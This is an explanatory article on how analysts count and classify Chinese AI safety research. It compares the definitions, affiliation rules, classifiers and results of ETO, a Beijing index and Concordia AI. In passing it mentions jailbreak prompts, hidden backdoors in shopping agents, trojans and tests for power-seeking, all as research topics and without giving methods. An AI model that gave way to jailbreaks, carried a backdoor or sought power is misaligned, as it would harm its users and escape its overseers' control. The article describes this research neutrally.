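# Counts and classifications of Chinese AI safety research

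## What a count of Chinese AI safety research has to define

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm through accident, misuse or behaviour their developers did not intend. Chinese companies build some of the world's leading AI models. Since the early 2020s, analysts in China and abroad have tried to measure how much safety research Chinese institutions produce, who does it and what it covers. Much of the interest is in frontier AI safety, which covers severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models and from narrower models in dangerous fields such as biology.

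From the West, China seems to produce little AI safety research. In the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a report card from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, reviewers gave the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- and DeepSeek an F. The American xAI and the French Mistral also got an F, and no developer got more than a C+. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by the Stanford researchers Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, reports "some evidence" that Chinese developers "may be less focused" on safety risks than American ones, in a passage quoted by the news site The Decoder.

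Chinese developers and researchers may do little of this work, do it where foreigners don't see it, or some of both. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but keeps the results private, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter article from the Special Competitive Studies Project in Washington. Report cards on companies also leave out universities, where most of the Chinese groups working on frontier safety seem to be. Outside impressions have been wrong, or at least late, before. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, wrote that for most of the preceding five years nobody could tell whether Chinese scientists and policymakers shared Western worries about extreme risks, but that "mounting evidence" now suggested they did.

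Several organisations have tried to replace impressions with numbers:

- Concordia AI, which Ng, in *AI Policy in China*, describes as a Beijing-based social enterprise, selects papers by hand for its State of AI Safety in China reports. It has briefed Western think tanks and Google DeepMind on them, and Wagner and Lindblad, in *AI Safety in China*, the organisation's newsletter, announced the latest edition in July 2026.
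- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University runs a data project, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which uses software to sort a huge publication database for anyone who wants to follow research trends by country.
- Western think tanks such as Carnegie mostly describe institutions, for readers who want to know whom in China they could talk to.
- Institutes linked to the Chinese state rank countries. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and partner institutes in Beijing, is meant to help governments recognise their own deficiencies.
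- SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, audits what companies publish about the safety of their models.

Before counting anything, each of these organisations had to decide what "safety" covers, what makes a piece of work Chinese, and what unit to count. Their results differ widely, and much of the difference comes from these decisions.

### What "safety" covers

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) defines safety as protecting people against broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, and security as protecting the systems themselves against attack. The Chinese phrase for "AI safety", *rengong zhineng anquan*, covers both. When the context doesn't show which one a Chinese writer means, Concordia AI translates the phrase as "AI safety/security", and so does the translation newsletter behind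 ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

The word also has a political sense. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) tried to measure it by looking at which terms appear near "safety" in official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. They scored pairs of terms by how often both appeared within a sliding window of 15 words. A score of 0 means that two terms appear together about as often as expected by chance, and a score of 1 means that they never appear apart. The term most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" (0.517) in the European texts and "robustness" (0.383) in the American ones. In the Chinese texts, the term most strongly associated with *anquan* was "stability" (0.242), followed by "evaluation/testing" and "rights/interests". Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments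 use the same vocabulary to regulate different things.

That claim is probably too strong for the data. The tables show "stability" in only 135 of the Chinese windows, 128 of which also contain *anquan*. If the window moves one word at a time, it catches each mention 15 times, so the finding is based on about nine mentions. "Robustness" appears in 15 American windows, which a single mention would produce. Only the European result, with "health" in 975 windows, is based on much text. The data also come from policy documents, not research papers, and a computer scientist in Beijing may well use *anquan* to mean exactly what a colleague in Berkeley means by "safety".

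Chinese technical standards are better evidence, because they specify what developers must test. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, reviewed a set of standards released in March 2025 by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The standards list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity and endangering national security. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. One set of sample questions, written with help from a body involved in drafting the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Chinese regulators class this kind of work as content security, which means preventing models from producing illegal or politically forbidden material. Human Rights in China's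 *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites a study from that month which found political requirements increasingly embedded in the standards for generative AI.

The China Media Project uses all this to dispute the view that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging, which it attributes to Matt Sheehan of Carnegie and Jack Clark of Anthropic, among others. Ten of the 17 Chinese companies that signed a safety pledge in December 2024 also contributed to these standards, so the "safety" they promised presumably covered political content as well. This is a fair warning about the word, but it doesn't show that frontier risks are missing from the Chinese agenda, and some of the same institutions have since added them. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a review of Chinese institutions, describes a testing platform at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT),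 a state-affiliated think tank, that scored models for gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". In February 2026, CAICT extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. An analyst who counts all of CAICT's tests as safety work will therefore get a much larger total than one who counts only the frontier tests, which start in 2026.

English-language definitions vary nearly as much. ETO notes that the field has no authoritative journal or accepted boundary, and counts research that helps AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. This includes work on fairness, explainability, robustness (whether a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or hostile) and alignment (the effort to make AI systems act on human values and intentions). It excludes most work on privacy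 and most policy research. Concordia AI has a far narrower scope, covering only papers about frontier models, chiefly large general-purpose models and models for scientific research.

A study of gender bias in a small program that sorts job applications counts as safety research for ETO but falls outside Concordia AI's scope. The same is true of a study of road-sign recognition that fails when somebody puts a sticker on the sign. In cybersecurity, Concordia AI excludes research on protecting a model's files from theft but includes research on people using a frontier model to carry out cyberattacks. ETO excludes research that uses AI to detect intruders in a network, because the AI there addresses the danger rather than causing it.

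Political content is hard to classify under both schemes. ETO's definition of an adverse side effect depends on what the system's creator or deployer intended, but it treats anything a reasonable third party would condemn as unintended. A Chinese company intends its chatbot to avoid certain statements about Taiwan, so a paper on making the chatbot avoid them more reliably could qualify, depending on who the reasonable third party is. Concordia AI's 2024 report includes among its notable papers a benchmark from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory that tests models for both ordinary harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony.

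### What makes a paper Chinese

Nearly every count starts from affiliation, the institution that an author gives on the paper. ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac counts an article for a country if at least one author belongs to an organisation there. Nationality doesn't matter, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford adds to the American total. ETO's early summary, *The state of global AI safety research*, used the looser term "Chinese authors" for its figures, while its later *Still a drop in the bucket* uses the more exact "Chinese-affiliated authors".

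A count based on affiliation still has to define where an organisation is. Where it can, ETO takes the country from a public registry of research organisations, so the registry entry can matter more than where the researchers worked. Concordia AI's list of key Chinese safety groups includes one group because of its ownership and another because of its location. The first is a team at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, whose safety researchers were based in the United States. The second is Microsoft Research Asia, which is in Beijing but belongs to an American company. A count also has to define whether China includes Hong Kong. Concordia AI's report covers work led from the University of Hong Kong, whereas the ETO *Documentation* for the underlying database warns that special administrative regions may or may not appear separately from the country they belong to.

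A count also has to define how many Chinese authors a paper needs to qualify. If one is enough, a paper by a Chinese and an American team counts once for each country, and adding the two national totals counts it twice. The alternative is to credit only whoever led the work. Concordia AI asks for a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors", which leaves room for judgement. When it identifies research groups, it looks at the last two or three names on a paper, which it calls anchor authors, because senior researchers who guide a project are usually listed last.

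The rule for assigning papers to organisations can change their ranking. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a LessWrong analysis that is not specifically about China, tried two rules. When each paper was assigned to one main organisation, Google DeepMind had 42 papers and came third, behind MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and the Canadian institute Mila. When each paper counted for every affiliated organisation, Google DeepMind had 107 and came first. Chinese institutions that often join foreign-led projects would also gain from the second rule.

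### Papers, groups, institutions or releases

Papers are the easiest thing to count. Both ETO and Concordia AI include preprints, which are manuscripts that researchers post online before peer review or without ever seeking it. The field moves so quickly that leaving them out would miss much of the recent work. To estimate influence as well as volume, analysts add up citations. A paper's citation count is the number of later publications that cite it. Citations take time to build up, so they favour older work, and they reflect attention, which is only loosely related to quality.

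An analyst selecting papers can include some that don't belong and miss some that do. Precision is the share of selected papers that belong, and recall is the share of papers that belong that the analyst selected. If 100 Chinese papers are about frontier safety and an analyst selects 80 papers, including 60 of those 100, precision is 75% and recall is 60%. Stricter selection tends to raise precision and lower recall. Concordia AI accepts this tradeoff because it wanted a dataset it could be confident in, and it says that many safety-relevant papers on smaller models are left out as a result. Both measures depend on how the analyst defines what belongs, so a classifier can do well by ETO's definition and still be a poor guide to frontier safety.

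Counting groups can give a different trend from counting papers. Between October 2023 and May 2024, while the monthly number of papers was rising steeply, Concordia AI's list of key groups shrank from 13 to 11 because Concordia had made its inclusion criteria stricter.

Other analysts study institutions rather than publications. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined just one, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the government safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Country indexes combine many kinds of evidence into one rating. The Chinese Academy of Sciences index compares 40 countries on six "pillars", including research, according to a summary from ABBL. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts countries into tiers and reserves the top tier for those where safety research connects institutions, funding,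 methods and results, so a country could publish thousands of papers and still miss that tier because it lacks a funding programme.

SemiAnalysis counts model releases. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it checked 857 releases from nine Chinese companies for published safety results that it could match to a particular model. This measures disclosure, so a company that tests every model but publishes no results would score zero.

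### One paper, several counts

Suppose a paper studies jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers its developers trained it to refuse. The lead author works at Tsinghua and a co-author works at a university in Singapore. To save money, they ran their experiments on a small model, well below the frontier, and they posted the paper in English as a preprint.

| Count | Does the paper enter? | Reason |
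|---|---|---|
| ETO, articles for China | Very likely | Hostile inputs fall under robustness, and one Tsinghua author is enough |
| ETO, articles for Singapore | Very likely | The same paper counts once for each country |
| Concordia AI, frontier safety papers | Probably not | The test model is too small |
| Concordia AI, key research groups | Probably not | Only papers in its frontier dataset count towards a group's total |
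| Carnegie, institutions | No | A single paper is not an institution |
| SemiAnalysis, model releases | No | The paper is not a developer's safety result for its own release |

Small changes could affect which counts include the paper. If the same attack had been run on a leading large model, the paper would meet Concordia AI's test of scope. Whether a Tsinghua group got credit for it would then depend on the order of the names. The group would get no credit if a Tsinghua student were the first of six authors and professors in Singapore were the last three. If the paper had been published only in Chinese, with no English title or abstract, ETO would have missed it. And if Alibaba had tried the same prompts on its own new model and published the results in the release notes, SemiAnalysis could have counted the release, but ETO and Concordia AI would have had no paper to count.

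## Publication counts made by automatic classification

To count safety papers for whole countries, analysts have to sort millions of articles, so they classify them with software and check a sample by hand. The two main counts of this kind, one from Georgetown and one from a group of institutes in Beijing, differ on whether the United States or China publishes more.

### CSET's citation clusters

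CSET's first count, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), used citation clusters instead of a trained classifier. The clusters came from the centre's Map of Science, which groups papers by their citation links. Toner and Acharya looked for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Interpretability research tries to make sense of the millions or billions of numbers inside a trained model. In reward learning, a system infers its goal, usually from people's behaviour or feedback, because a programmer can't easily write that goal down.

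They drew up a list of search terms, such as "adversarial example" and "inverse reinforcement learning", from three overviews of AI safety. They then found 42 clusters in which at least half of the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained one of the terms. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and dropped the irrelevant ones, such as those about spelling correction or health records, which left 13. Finally, they read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of the 13 and kept the eight clusters in which at least 40% of the papers looked relevant.

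The eight clusters held 15,197 papers. Going by the estimates for each cluster, a little over four-fifths of these were about safety. The cluster with the highest share, 96%, covered adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Clustering picks up papers that use none of the search terms but cite the same literature. It also misses some papers. For example, some reward learning work was probably in a large cluster on ordinary reinforcement learning, which the method would have excluded.

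The United States led in all three areas. China's robustness output grew fast between 2018 and 2020, though American papers clearly outnumbered Chinese ones. China was much further behind in interpretability. The European Union was a close second there, perhaps because European privacy law seemed to promise people an explanation of automated decisions. In reward learning, China was third. The eight clusters together made up less than 1% of the world's AI research.

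Toner and Acharya also ran some searches with Chinese translations of their terms, in a corpus that still included the main Chinese-language database at the time. They found no further clusters, and took this to mean that Chinese researchers either published such work in English or cited enough English papers to end up in the same clusters. This informal check could only detect concentrations of papers, so it would have missed a few hundred Chinese-language safety papers spread thinly over many clusters.

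### How ETO's classifier works

ETO judges articles one at a time for its Research Almanac. It starts from the Merged Academic Corpus, which combines over 280 million scholarly articles from the commercial source The Lens and the open platforms arXiv, Papers with Code, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. The same article often appears in several of these sources, so a program merges records that match, for example, in title and abstract or in title and publication year.

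A second program picks out the articles about AI. ETO trained it on titles and abstracts from arXiv, a preprint server where authors tag their papers by subject and editors correct the tags. ETO then ran it on every article in the corpus from 2010 onwards that has an English title or abstract. An article has to pass both this filter and the safety classifier, so a safety paper that the filter doesn't classify as AI research is excluded.

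To build the safety classifier, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not, using ETO's broad definition. ETO told them to count an article only if safety was its main subject, and to leave out unclear cases. A short impact assessment at the end of a paper on something else didn't qualify, and neither did a new method that makes AI systems more accurate in general. To test the definition in practice, other CSET researchers labelled 256 of the articles again without seeing the first labels. The two sets of labels agreed for 75% of these.

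A few thousand examples are not many for training a classifier, and reading more articles would have taken a lot of staff time. ETO therefore used weak supervision, in which developers write simple rules, called labelling functions, and combine their rough labels for each article. A hypothetical function might label any article with "adversarial attack" in its title as safety research. ETO wrote 83 functions. Of these, 69 matched words, text patterns or dates in an article's title, abstract, venue or year, and the other 14 checked whether the article belonged to a group with similar vocabulary. ETO kept only functions with a precision of at least 74%, measured on articles it had set aside for development.

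Each rule is crude on its own, but together they covered 99% of the development articles, with about five votes per article, and contradicted each other on roughly a tenth. Software combined the votes into a probable label for every article in a much larger pool, which included 15,000 AI articles that nobody had read. ETO then used these "weak" labels to train a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns features of a text into a probability. The classifier can learn words that tend to appear alongside those in the rules, so it can recognise articles that match none of the rules.

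ETO tested the classifier by comparing its output with the staff's own labels on articles held out for validation. Precision was 73.1%, so about 27 of every 100 articles the classifier flagged didn't belong. Recall was 79.8%, so it missed about 20 of every 100 articles that did belong. The F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 76.3%.

These scores may not carry over to the Almanac. ETO also published a macro-averaged F1 of 82.5%, which is the mean of the F1 scores for safety and non-safety articles. Together, the scores imply that about 31% of the validation articles were safety research and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the others. Its error rate must be lower across AI research as a whole, because a 13% rate would have produced over 150,000 false hits among the 1.2 million AI articles that ETO counted for 2017 to 2022, and ETO counted only about 30,000 safety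 articles in total. The validation articles must therefore have been unusually hard to tell apart. ETO drew part of its sample from conferences and workshops close to safety, which would help explain this. The precision of the real count could be well above or well below 73%, and ETO has published no figure for it.

The 75% agreement between human readers also looks fairly modest, since two people who each marked 31% of the articles as safety research at random would still agree 57% of the time. The disagreement reflects how hard it is to decide what counts as AI safety research.

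### Three releases

ETO has published results for three overlapping periods. The total in the last row is calculated from the American count and share, not taken from ETO.

| Release | Years covered | Safety articles | American share | Chinese share | American share of top-cited | Chinese share of top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
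| 2025 | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2026 | 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

In the 2024 release, safety made up about 2% of all AI research. Semafor, the news site that first reported the figures, wrote that safety accounted for 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones between 2017 and 2021. These percentages depend on how much other AI research each country publishes. According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, 25% of AI articles from 2017 to 2022 had Chinese authors and 18% had American ones. The American share of safety research was therefore more than twice the American share of all AI research, while China's share of safety research was about half its share of the whole field.

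In the 2024 release, Chinese authors appeared on 12% of safety articles but on 20% of the top-cited ones, which ETO defines as the 10% with the most citations in each publication year. American authors appeared on 58% of the top-cited articles.

By the 2025 update, the American share of top-cited articles had fallen from 58% to 44%. ETO wrote that American authors had dropped "a couple percentage points relative to European authors", and that the difference might not mean anything because the numbers are "fuzzy estimates". The caution is fair, but the American lead over Europe among these articles shrank from 43 points to 27, which is much more than a couple of points.

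The current Almanac, which covers 2019 to 2024, has ETO's most detailed figures:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | 11,829 | 6,772 |
| Growth from 2019 to 2024 | 66% | 365% |
| Citations per article | 48.1 | 35.5 |
| Top-cited articles | 1,643 | 916 |
| Citations per top-cited article | 235.3 | 171.8 |

Over the six years, American institutions published about 75% more safety articles than Chinese ones, but the gap was probably much smaller by 2024. If output had grown at a steady rate in each country, American institutions would have published around 2,500 articles that year and Chinese ones around 2,100. The actual figures will differ somewhat, because growth is never that smooth and because ETO warns that its data for the latest two years may be incomplete.

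American articles have more citations on average, but about 14% of each country's articles are top-cited. About three-quarters of the difference in the averages comes from these top-cited articles, because the American ones have far more citations each. Age also matters, because Chinese output has grown so fast that the typical Chinese article is newer and has had less time to be cited. The top-cited list mostly corrects for this by comparing articles only with others from the same year, so it is a better guide than the average to how often Chinese safety work gets noticed, though it counts citations from other Chinese researchers the same as any others.

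Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences rank second and third on the Almanac's list of organisations, with 588 and 494 safety articles, behind Carnegie Mellon University with 646. In the 2025 update Tsinghua was fifth and every other institution in the top ten was American. Tsinghua now ranks first by number of top-cited articles, with 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences ranks eighth with 83. The pattern is the same as for the countries. A quarter of Tsinghua's safety articles are top-cited, compared with a fifth of Carnegie Mellon's, but Carnegie Mellon's top-cited articles average more than twice as many citations.

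Three of the ten companies with the most articles are Chinese: Tencent with 162, Alibaba with 125 and Baidu with 76. Their averages range from 63 to 78 citations per article, about twice the Chinese average and more than IBM's or Amazon's. The list doesn't reliably show which companies build the leading models. DeepSeek isn't on it, and a company needed 76 articles in six years to make the top ten, which is a lot for a young company. Semafor noted in 2024 that OpenAI wasn't a major contributor in ETO's data either. ETO also doesn't combine the parts of an organisation, so papers from a company's separately named laboratory may not count towards the parent.

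### Why the American share fell by half

Between the first release and the third, the American share of safety articles fell from 40% to 21%, while the Chinese share stayed at 12%. ETO hasn't explained this. Its note accompanying the 2026 release, *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, mentions "more accurate author-affiliation metadata" but not the effect on the safety figures.

Part of the fall is probably real. American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 119% in Britain, 139% in Germany and 1,481% in India. American growth also lagged in research on autonomy, which includes self-driving cars. ETO found that American output in that field grew by 28% over the same years, while Chinese output grew by 268%.

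Slower growth can't fully explain this, because the American count fell. In the 2025 update, 30% of about 45,000 articles had American authors, or roughly 13,500. The next release dropped 2018 and added 2024, when American institutions published considerably more, so the total should have risen to between 14,000 and 15,000. Instead it fell to 11,829. ETO must have removed or reassigned many of the articles it had previously counted as American safety research, perhaps a fifth of them.

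ETO's change log lists an October 2025 update to its data sources and to the program that matches the affiliation on a paper to an organisation and a country. The update could have lowered the American count if the old program had wrongly placed some organisations in the United States, or if the new one fails to place some that belong there. The log lists no change to the safety classifier, but new data sources could still have altered which articles it processed and how much text it had for each.

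Missing affiliations are another likely factor. When ETO can't find a country for any of an article's authors, it includes the article in the worldwide total but doesn't count it for any country, which lowers every country's share. ETO doesn't publish the number of such safety articles, but it is presumably large. The ten leading countries have about 31,800 of the roughly 56,000 articles, even with international papers counted more than once. Filling the gap with articles from other countries would take at least 25 more countries that each publish as much as Japan, which is in tenth place with 931.

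Missing affiliations are especially common for preprints. Databases often list a preprint's authors without their institutions, which then have to be extracted from the text. *Project Results From COMET* (Price, 2026) reports that the project trained a language model to do this and produced the first open set of affiliations for the whole of arXiv, covering papers up to December 2025. Affiliation data may also have got worse at OpenAlex, one of ETO's sources. Jahn, who writes about scholarly databases, notes that users reported less complete affiliations there after a new version came out in November 2025. That could have affected the 2026 release, but not the earlier drop from 40% to 30%.

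If, for example, a third of the safety articles in the current Almanac had no known country, the American share of the remainder would be about 31% and the Chinese share about 18%. Missing data would normally lower every country's share, but the European share barely moved between the first two releases, from 19% to 18%. Either most of the missing affiliations were on American articles, or real growth in Europe and China made up for them. The published data are not enough to tell which. Comparing countries within a release is safer than treating the three releases as a trend, since a change in ETO's data processing would look like a change in research.

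### What uneven recall can do to a comparison

Even within one release, the classifier's error rates may differ between countries. As an invented example, suppose that Chinese institutions have published 1,000 safety papers and that a classifier has a precision of 75%, meaning that 75% of the papers it flags are safety papers. If its recall is 70%, it finds 700 of the 1,000 and wrongly flags about 233 others, so the published count is 933. If its recall is 55% and its precision is unchanged, it finds 550 and the count is 733.

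If American institutions had also published 1,000 safety papers, and the classifier had a recall of 70% for American papers and 55% for Chinese ones, the published figures would be 933 and 733. The United States would appear to lead by 27% although the two countries had published the same number of papers. Uneven precision also distorts the comparison, but in the opposite direction, because more false hits raise a country's count.

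ETO doesn't break down its validation scores by country, so outsiders can't tell whether its recall varies by country, but there are reasons to suspect that it does. Most of the labelling functions match text, and they have very little to match when an article from a Chinese journal has an English title but no English abstract. A team that describes its work as "content security" may also be studying the same failures as a team that writes about "alignment", and a classifier that learned from English-language safety papers could easily find only the second team's work. ETO's definition also makes an article less likely to qualify if it relies on benchmark gains as evidence of its value. If Chinese researchers more often present a defence against attacks as an engineering improvement, the classifier will miss more of their work.

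Uneven recall probably explains some of the American lead but not all of it. If precision were equal, ETO's recall for American papers would have to be 1.75 times its recall for Chinese ones to explain the whole lead, for instance 80% against 46%. A gap that wide seems unlikely for articles in English. This reasoning applies only to articles with an English title or abstract, since the classifier doesn't process any others.

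### A Chinese count with China in front

In its February 2025 index, the Beijing-based International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance counted slightly more safety papers from China (9,521, or 28.8% of the total for 40 countries) than from the United States (9,319, or 28.1%). The centre's director, Zeng Yi, also leads the wider AGILE Index, which rates countries on how well they govern AI. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu et al., 2025) added two indicators: the number of papers on "safety and security" and their share of each country's AI publications.

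Both indexes use DBLP, a computer science bibliography. For the AGILE Index, Zeng and colleagues count a paper as AI research if it appeared in a recognised AI journal or conference, or if its title contains a term such as "neural networks". To identify safety papers, the February index used DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, together with keywords based on the International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts. The two-sentence description of this step doesn't explain how the model and keywords were used together and gives no precision or recall, so readers can't tell how accurate the count is. ETO's validation has problems, but readers can examine it.

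Some of the disagreement with ETO must come from scope. The Beijing index sorts safety papers into 13 topics, including governance and policy, and privacy and data security. It names the latter, along with alignment, as a focus of recent research. ETO leaves out most work on privacy and public policy. The Beijing index clearly defines safety broadly, since it classifies 9.1% of Singapore's AI publications as safety research, whereas ETO's figure for the world was about 2%. If Chinese institutions publish a lot on data security, as the double meaning of *anquan* (both "safety" and "security") might suggest, a count that includes it will favour them.

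When an author's address is missing, ETO leaves the country blank, while Zeng and colleagues infer it from the author's usual co-authors. A researcher with no listed institution who mostly publishes with colleagues in Beijing counts as Chinese. This recovers papers that ETO can't assign to a country, but some of the guesses are wrong, mostly for people who work abroad but collaborate with colleagues at home.

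The percentages aren't comparable either, because the Beijing shares add up to 100% over 40 countries, whereas ETO's are shares of all safety articles, including those with no known country. The ratio of Chinese to US papers is a better measure. China has 2% more safety papers than the United States in the Beijing count and 43% fewer in ETO's.

A lead of 2% is too small to mean much when the method has no published error rate. In the same team's count of AI governance papers, which it identifies by title words such as "privacy" and "transparency", the United States leads by 28% to 26%. Neither side's funding is neutral. Chinese state research programmes paid for the AGILE Index, and CSET has received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity that Semafor links to AI safety advocacy. But the choices about scope and missing data seem enough to produce the disagreement without bias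 on either side.

Later work by the Beijing team provides less data for comparison. Zeng also co-led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which lists domestic safety research, as recorded in DBLP and arXiv, among its 130 detailed indicators. The report publishes grades for broader groups of indicators but no paper counts. ETO has added separate Almanac pages on adversarial machine learning and on AI and information privacy, so readers can now compare the two countries on at least some of the privacy research that ETO's safety count excludes and the Beijing count includes.

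## Concordia AI's hand-selected database and reports

Concordia AI's staff choose papers one at a time and include only research on frontier models. They therefore counted only about 18 Chinese papers a month in 2024, roughly a tenth of what ETO's figures imply for that year. But their count comes closer than ETO's to showing whether Chinese researchers work on severe risks, and Concordia publishes the list of papers it includes.

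The count is one part of the State of AI Safety in China reports, which also cover Chinese regulation, diplomacy, companies, expert opinion and opinion polls. The first edition came out in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, where Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, shared it with other participants. It was about 160 pages long, according to *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, a forum post that reprints its executive summary. Later editions came out in May 2024, July 2025 and July 2026. Between the second and third editions, Concordia extended its database of papers and gave the results in its newsletter's review of 2024.

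### How Concordia selects and sorts papers

According to the Spring 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia collected Chinese preprints and papers released from April 2023 onwards, with help from a network of outside collaborators.

Concordia considered how general a model was and how much harm it could do when deciding whether it was at the frontier. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 counted as frontier models, but the older GPT-3 didn't. Dangerous narrow models, such as those for bioengineering, also counted. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, didn't count.

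Concordia restricts its database more by type of model than by type of risk. A paper on watermarking, which hides a signal in machine-written text so that software can recognise it later, qualifies if a large language model wrote the text. So does a paper on using a language model to spot deepfakes. Neither topic has much to do with catastrophe. Because Concordia calls everything in the database frontier AI safety research, a reader could easily mistake the total for the number of Chinese papers on risks such as bioweapons and loss of control. The number of papers on those risks must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

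Concordia sorts the papers into six research directions, which it adapted from the work of Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher:

| Direction | What it covers | Example from the Spring 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Controlling what AI systems tend to do and making it beneficial | A Tianjin University test of whether value alignment carries over between languages |
| Robustness | Resistance to outside interference | Hidden backdoors in shopping agents, by Peking University and WeChat AI |
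| Systemic safety | Wider risks, including cyberattacks, scientific misuse and deepfakes | A benchmark for chemical misuse, by Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China |
| Monitoring (evaluations) | Detecting dangerous abilities as they emerge | Tianjin University's tests for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness" |
| Monitoring (interpretability) | Explaining what happens inside a model | A Peking University method for reading a model's "beliefs" from its internal activity |
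| Monitoring (other) | Trojans, calibration and other topics | None highlighted |

The directions overlap. A trojan is much the same as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, yet Concordia puts trojans under monitoring and backdoor attacks under robustness. It puts unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model, under alignment, but by the end of 2024 some Chinese researchers were using unlearning to defend models against jailbreaks, which are a robustness problem. Small differences between the shares of two directions therefore don't mean much.

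### From papers to research groups

Concordia uses the same papers to identify what it calls key research groups. A group qualifies if at least one of its researchers is an anchor author, meaning one of the last two or three authors listed, on at least three papers in the database. A group with three professors who are each an anchor author on only one paper doesn't qualify.

The rule favours large laboratories where one professor is listed near the end of every paper's author list. It can also miss a younger researcher who did most of the work on several papers as first author. But it excludes groups that published one safety paper because the subject was fashionable, which fits Concordia's aim of listing groups with a sustained interest.

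Concordia then looked for signs of quality. It checked whether the anchor authors had reported a best-paper award or nomination from any of nine leading machine learning conferences, and whether Stanford University researchers had ranked them among the most cited 2% of scientists in their field. Of the 11 groups in the Spring 2024 edition, six had someone with an award or nomination, seven had someone in the ranking, and eight met at least one of the two criteria. Concordia concluded that the groups were likely to do high-quality safety research.

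This is weak evidence. The ranking used citations up to the end of 2022, about when ChatGPT came out, so it mostly reflects work on other subjects. A whole group qualifies if it has one distinguished member. The anchor-author rule also selects senior people who publish a lot, and they tend to do well in citation rankings anyway. Concordia gives no comparison group, so prolific professors in another branch of machine learning might have scored just as well. It calls the two measures incomplete and lagging, and encourages readers to judge the papers themselves.

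The same edition has better evidence, though only for one paper. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, put a study of unlearning by ByteDance's Responsible AI team on its list of the best machine learning safety papers of 2023. This evidence is better because outsiders judged the safety research itself rather than its authors' earlier careers.

### The figures from each edition

The first edition listed 13 key groups. For the second, Concordia raised the minimum to three frontier safety papers over the past year and removed five of the 13 for publishing too little relevant work since 2023. It also merged two Tsinghua groups because the same professor, Huang Minlie, led the relevant work at both. It then added four new groups, for a total of 11.

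Concordia counted an average of six papers a month over the first seven months of its data and nearly 15 a month over the next six. In its review of 2024, Concordia extended the data to mid-December of that year and found 24 key groups. Five of these were at private companies, up from two in May.

The 2025 edition covers May 2024 to June 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter issue on that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. The 2026 edition extends the coverage to June 2026. Wagner and Lindblad announced it on 14 July with a companion website, aisafetychina.com, for browsing the papers and groups. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives the edition's main figures as 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, and 28 key groups.

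| Period | Papers a month | Where Concordia reported it |
|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 on average | Spring 2024 edition |
| November 2023 to April 2024 | nearly 15 on average | Spring 2024 edition |
| 2023, from April | about 7 on average | Review of 2024 |
| 2024, to mid-December | about 18 on average | Review of 2024 |
| June 2025 | around 36 | 2026 edition |
| April 2026 | 57 | 2026 edition |

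Universities account for most of the groups throughout, with at least seven of the 11 in the Spring 2024 edition and 20 of the 28 in the 2026 edition. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten in the latest edition. At the April 2026 rate, that would be five or six papers a month, nearly as many as Concordia found each month in the whole country in mid-2023. However, co-authorship is a looser test than the one Concordia uses for groups, because one laboratory researcher in the middle of a long author list is enough.

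### How the topics moved

In spring 2024, alignment had the most papers. Chinese researchers had started to move beyond reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to earn better ratings. Some groups worked on unlearning. Others tried to align several AI agents that work together, or asked whose values a model should follow.

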